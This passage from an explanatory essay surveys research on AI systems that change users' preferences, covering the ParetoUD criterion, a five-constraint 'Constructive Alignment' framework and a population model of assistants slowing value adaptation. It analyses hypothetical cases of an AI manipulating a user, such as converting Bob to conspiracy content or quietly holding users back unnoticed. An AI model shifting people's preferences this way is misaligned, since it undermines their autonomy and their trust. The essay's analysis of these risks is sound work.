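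Doing nothing always satisfies this condition, so the researchers also require the policy to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other policy that satisfies the condition is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. They call the combined objective *ParetoUD*.

The criterion does sometimes allow an agent to act. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor either way. The future cook would prefer to be a cook, the future teacher would prefer to be a teacher, and the undecided Taylor is indifferent between the two. All three selves agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the criterion allows the AI to persuade Taylor either way but doesn't allow it to do nothing. It doesn't settle which career the AI should choose, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide Taylor's career. Carroll and colleagues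 suggest that methods from voting theory might divide the gains among a person's selves more fairly.

For Bob, the result is different. These are the totals over ten steps:

| What the system does | By original Bob's preferences | By converted Bob's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | −1,000 |
| Shows conspiracy content once | −10 | −800 |
| Shows it every time | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The original Bob loses 110 points with each showing, so by his standard even one is worse than doing nothing. Converted Bob's gain of 200 points each time can't offset this, because the criterion never adds one version's gains to another's losses. One advantage of this is that the two Bobs need no common scale. The only policy the criterion allows is to do nothing. This remains true if Bob is already converted when the system starts, so the criterion also avoids locking him in.

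Diana's trainer must also do nothing, for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion will be this conservative in many settings. They suggest that designers might reconsider building the system at all if no action is unambiguously good. That seems reasonable for a system whose only available action is to show Bob conspiracy theories, but it would be drastic for a tutor whose pupil would rather not study.

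*Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes, so the criterion would often recommend it in practice. Taylor's case shows that passing isn't enough, because a better policy can displace inaction. But better policies become harder to find as the number of states of mind the agent could produce grows, since each one adds a veto. The criterion may therefore allow an agent to do less for a person when it has more ways of influencing them. Suppose Bob's system could also teach him to check sources. The original Bob might welcome the lessons, but converted Bob might rate them worse than inaction. Converted Bob could then block them, even if the system never actually converts Bob.

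ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, and he ends up anxious and dissatisfied when an AI persuades him to aim higher. The paper lists this persuasion as satisfying ParetoUD. Charlie would rather drink two units than one if his aim is at least two, so every version of him approves of the extra water. Each reward function scores the outcome as if his aim stayed fixed, and none of them accounts for whether he is calm or anxious. The researchers mark this result as hard to assess.

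### Several limits at once

*Constructive Alignment* treats preference change as the thing to govern, and does not look for a single test that every acceptable change must pass. In its model, the system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, which includes both how well their life goes and how far it satisfies their preferences. The system must do so within five constraints:

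- *Inner coherence* limits the accumulated conflict between a person's urges, practical goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person, by the preferences they hold at the end, would rather the interaction had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast preferences move away from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow on average.
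- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favors keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

The combination handles Bob's case better than endorsement alone. After his conversion, Bob approves of what happened to him, but if the conspiracy theories are false, the system has increased his factual errors and so violated the constraint on beliefs.

Alice is a harder case. Suppose her assistant soothes her without telling her anything false, so that she still knows the risks of fast food but cares less about them. Her inner coherence improves because her appetite no longer conflicts with her concern for her health. She endorses the result, and her beliefs are as accurate as before. Whether the assistant may change her in this way then depends largely on the limit on influence, and so on the baseline and the amount of change the designer allows. But the size of a change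 is a poor guide to its value. In the model, Diana's change is the same size as Bob's, so a limit that allowed one would allow the other unless the designer set it separately for each case.

The paper's "meta-preferences" are standards it chooses based on research about how people form preferences, not the higher-order preferences of any particular user. The paper acknowledges that these standards are not uniquely correct, and it does not specify the measures of distance or the permitted amounts. It measures endorsement at one chosen time, although someone might approve of an interaction after a week and regret it after a year. It suggests that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer period. Its most practical recommendation is that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A persistent, personalized assistant needs stronger guarantees than a system with a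 slight and passing effect on its users, which may need few of these requirements.

### When a whole society's values change

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, take the question from one person to a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Their model gives each user a set of values V. The assistant keeps an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions. Leaving out random variation and the influence of neighbors, each step changes the user's values by

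α(M − V) + w(E − V)

and the assistant's estimate by λ(V − M). The number w is how quickly users learn from their surroundings, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but in the model it measures how strongly the assistant pulls its user back towards its record of who they were.

If conditions drift steadily, the user's values trail behind them by (α + λ)/(λw) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the user. At the paper's defaults (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the delay is 40 steps. It would be 20 steps without the pull and 120 with α at 0.5. But the gap between the user and the assistant is always 1/λ, or 10 steps, however strong the pull is, so users get no sign that the assistant is holding them back. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, users whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while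 those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

Tomašev and colleagues connect this result to Pettigrew's weights. An assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when the user has fallen behind, the assistant should both weaken its pull and update its estimate of the user's preferences faster. If it only weakens its pull, the outdated estimate will draw the user back later.

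The simulations show how an assistant could slow a society's adaptation without anyone noticing, but they rest on the assumption that adaptation is good. The model defines a user's utility by closeness to E, so anything that delays the user's move toward E counts as harm. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, where attachment to older values might protect people. The proposed remedy depends on the same assumption, because the assistant has to estimate E to know when to stop preserving old values. If most of Bob's neighbors became conspiracy theorists and life grew easier for those who joined them, his reluctance would count as a failure to adapt. His assistant would then do less to preserve his old values, even though he might want help keeping them.
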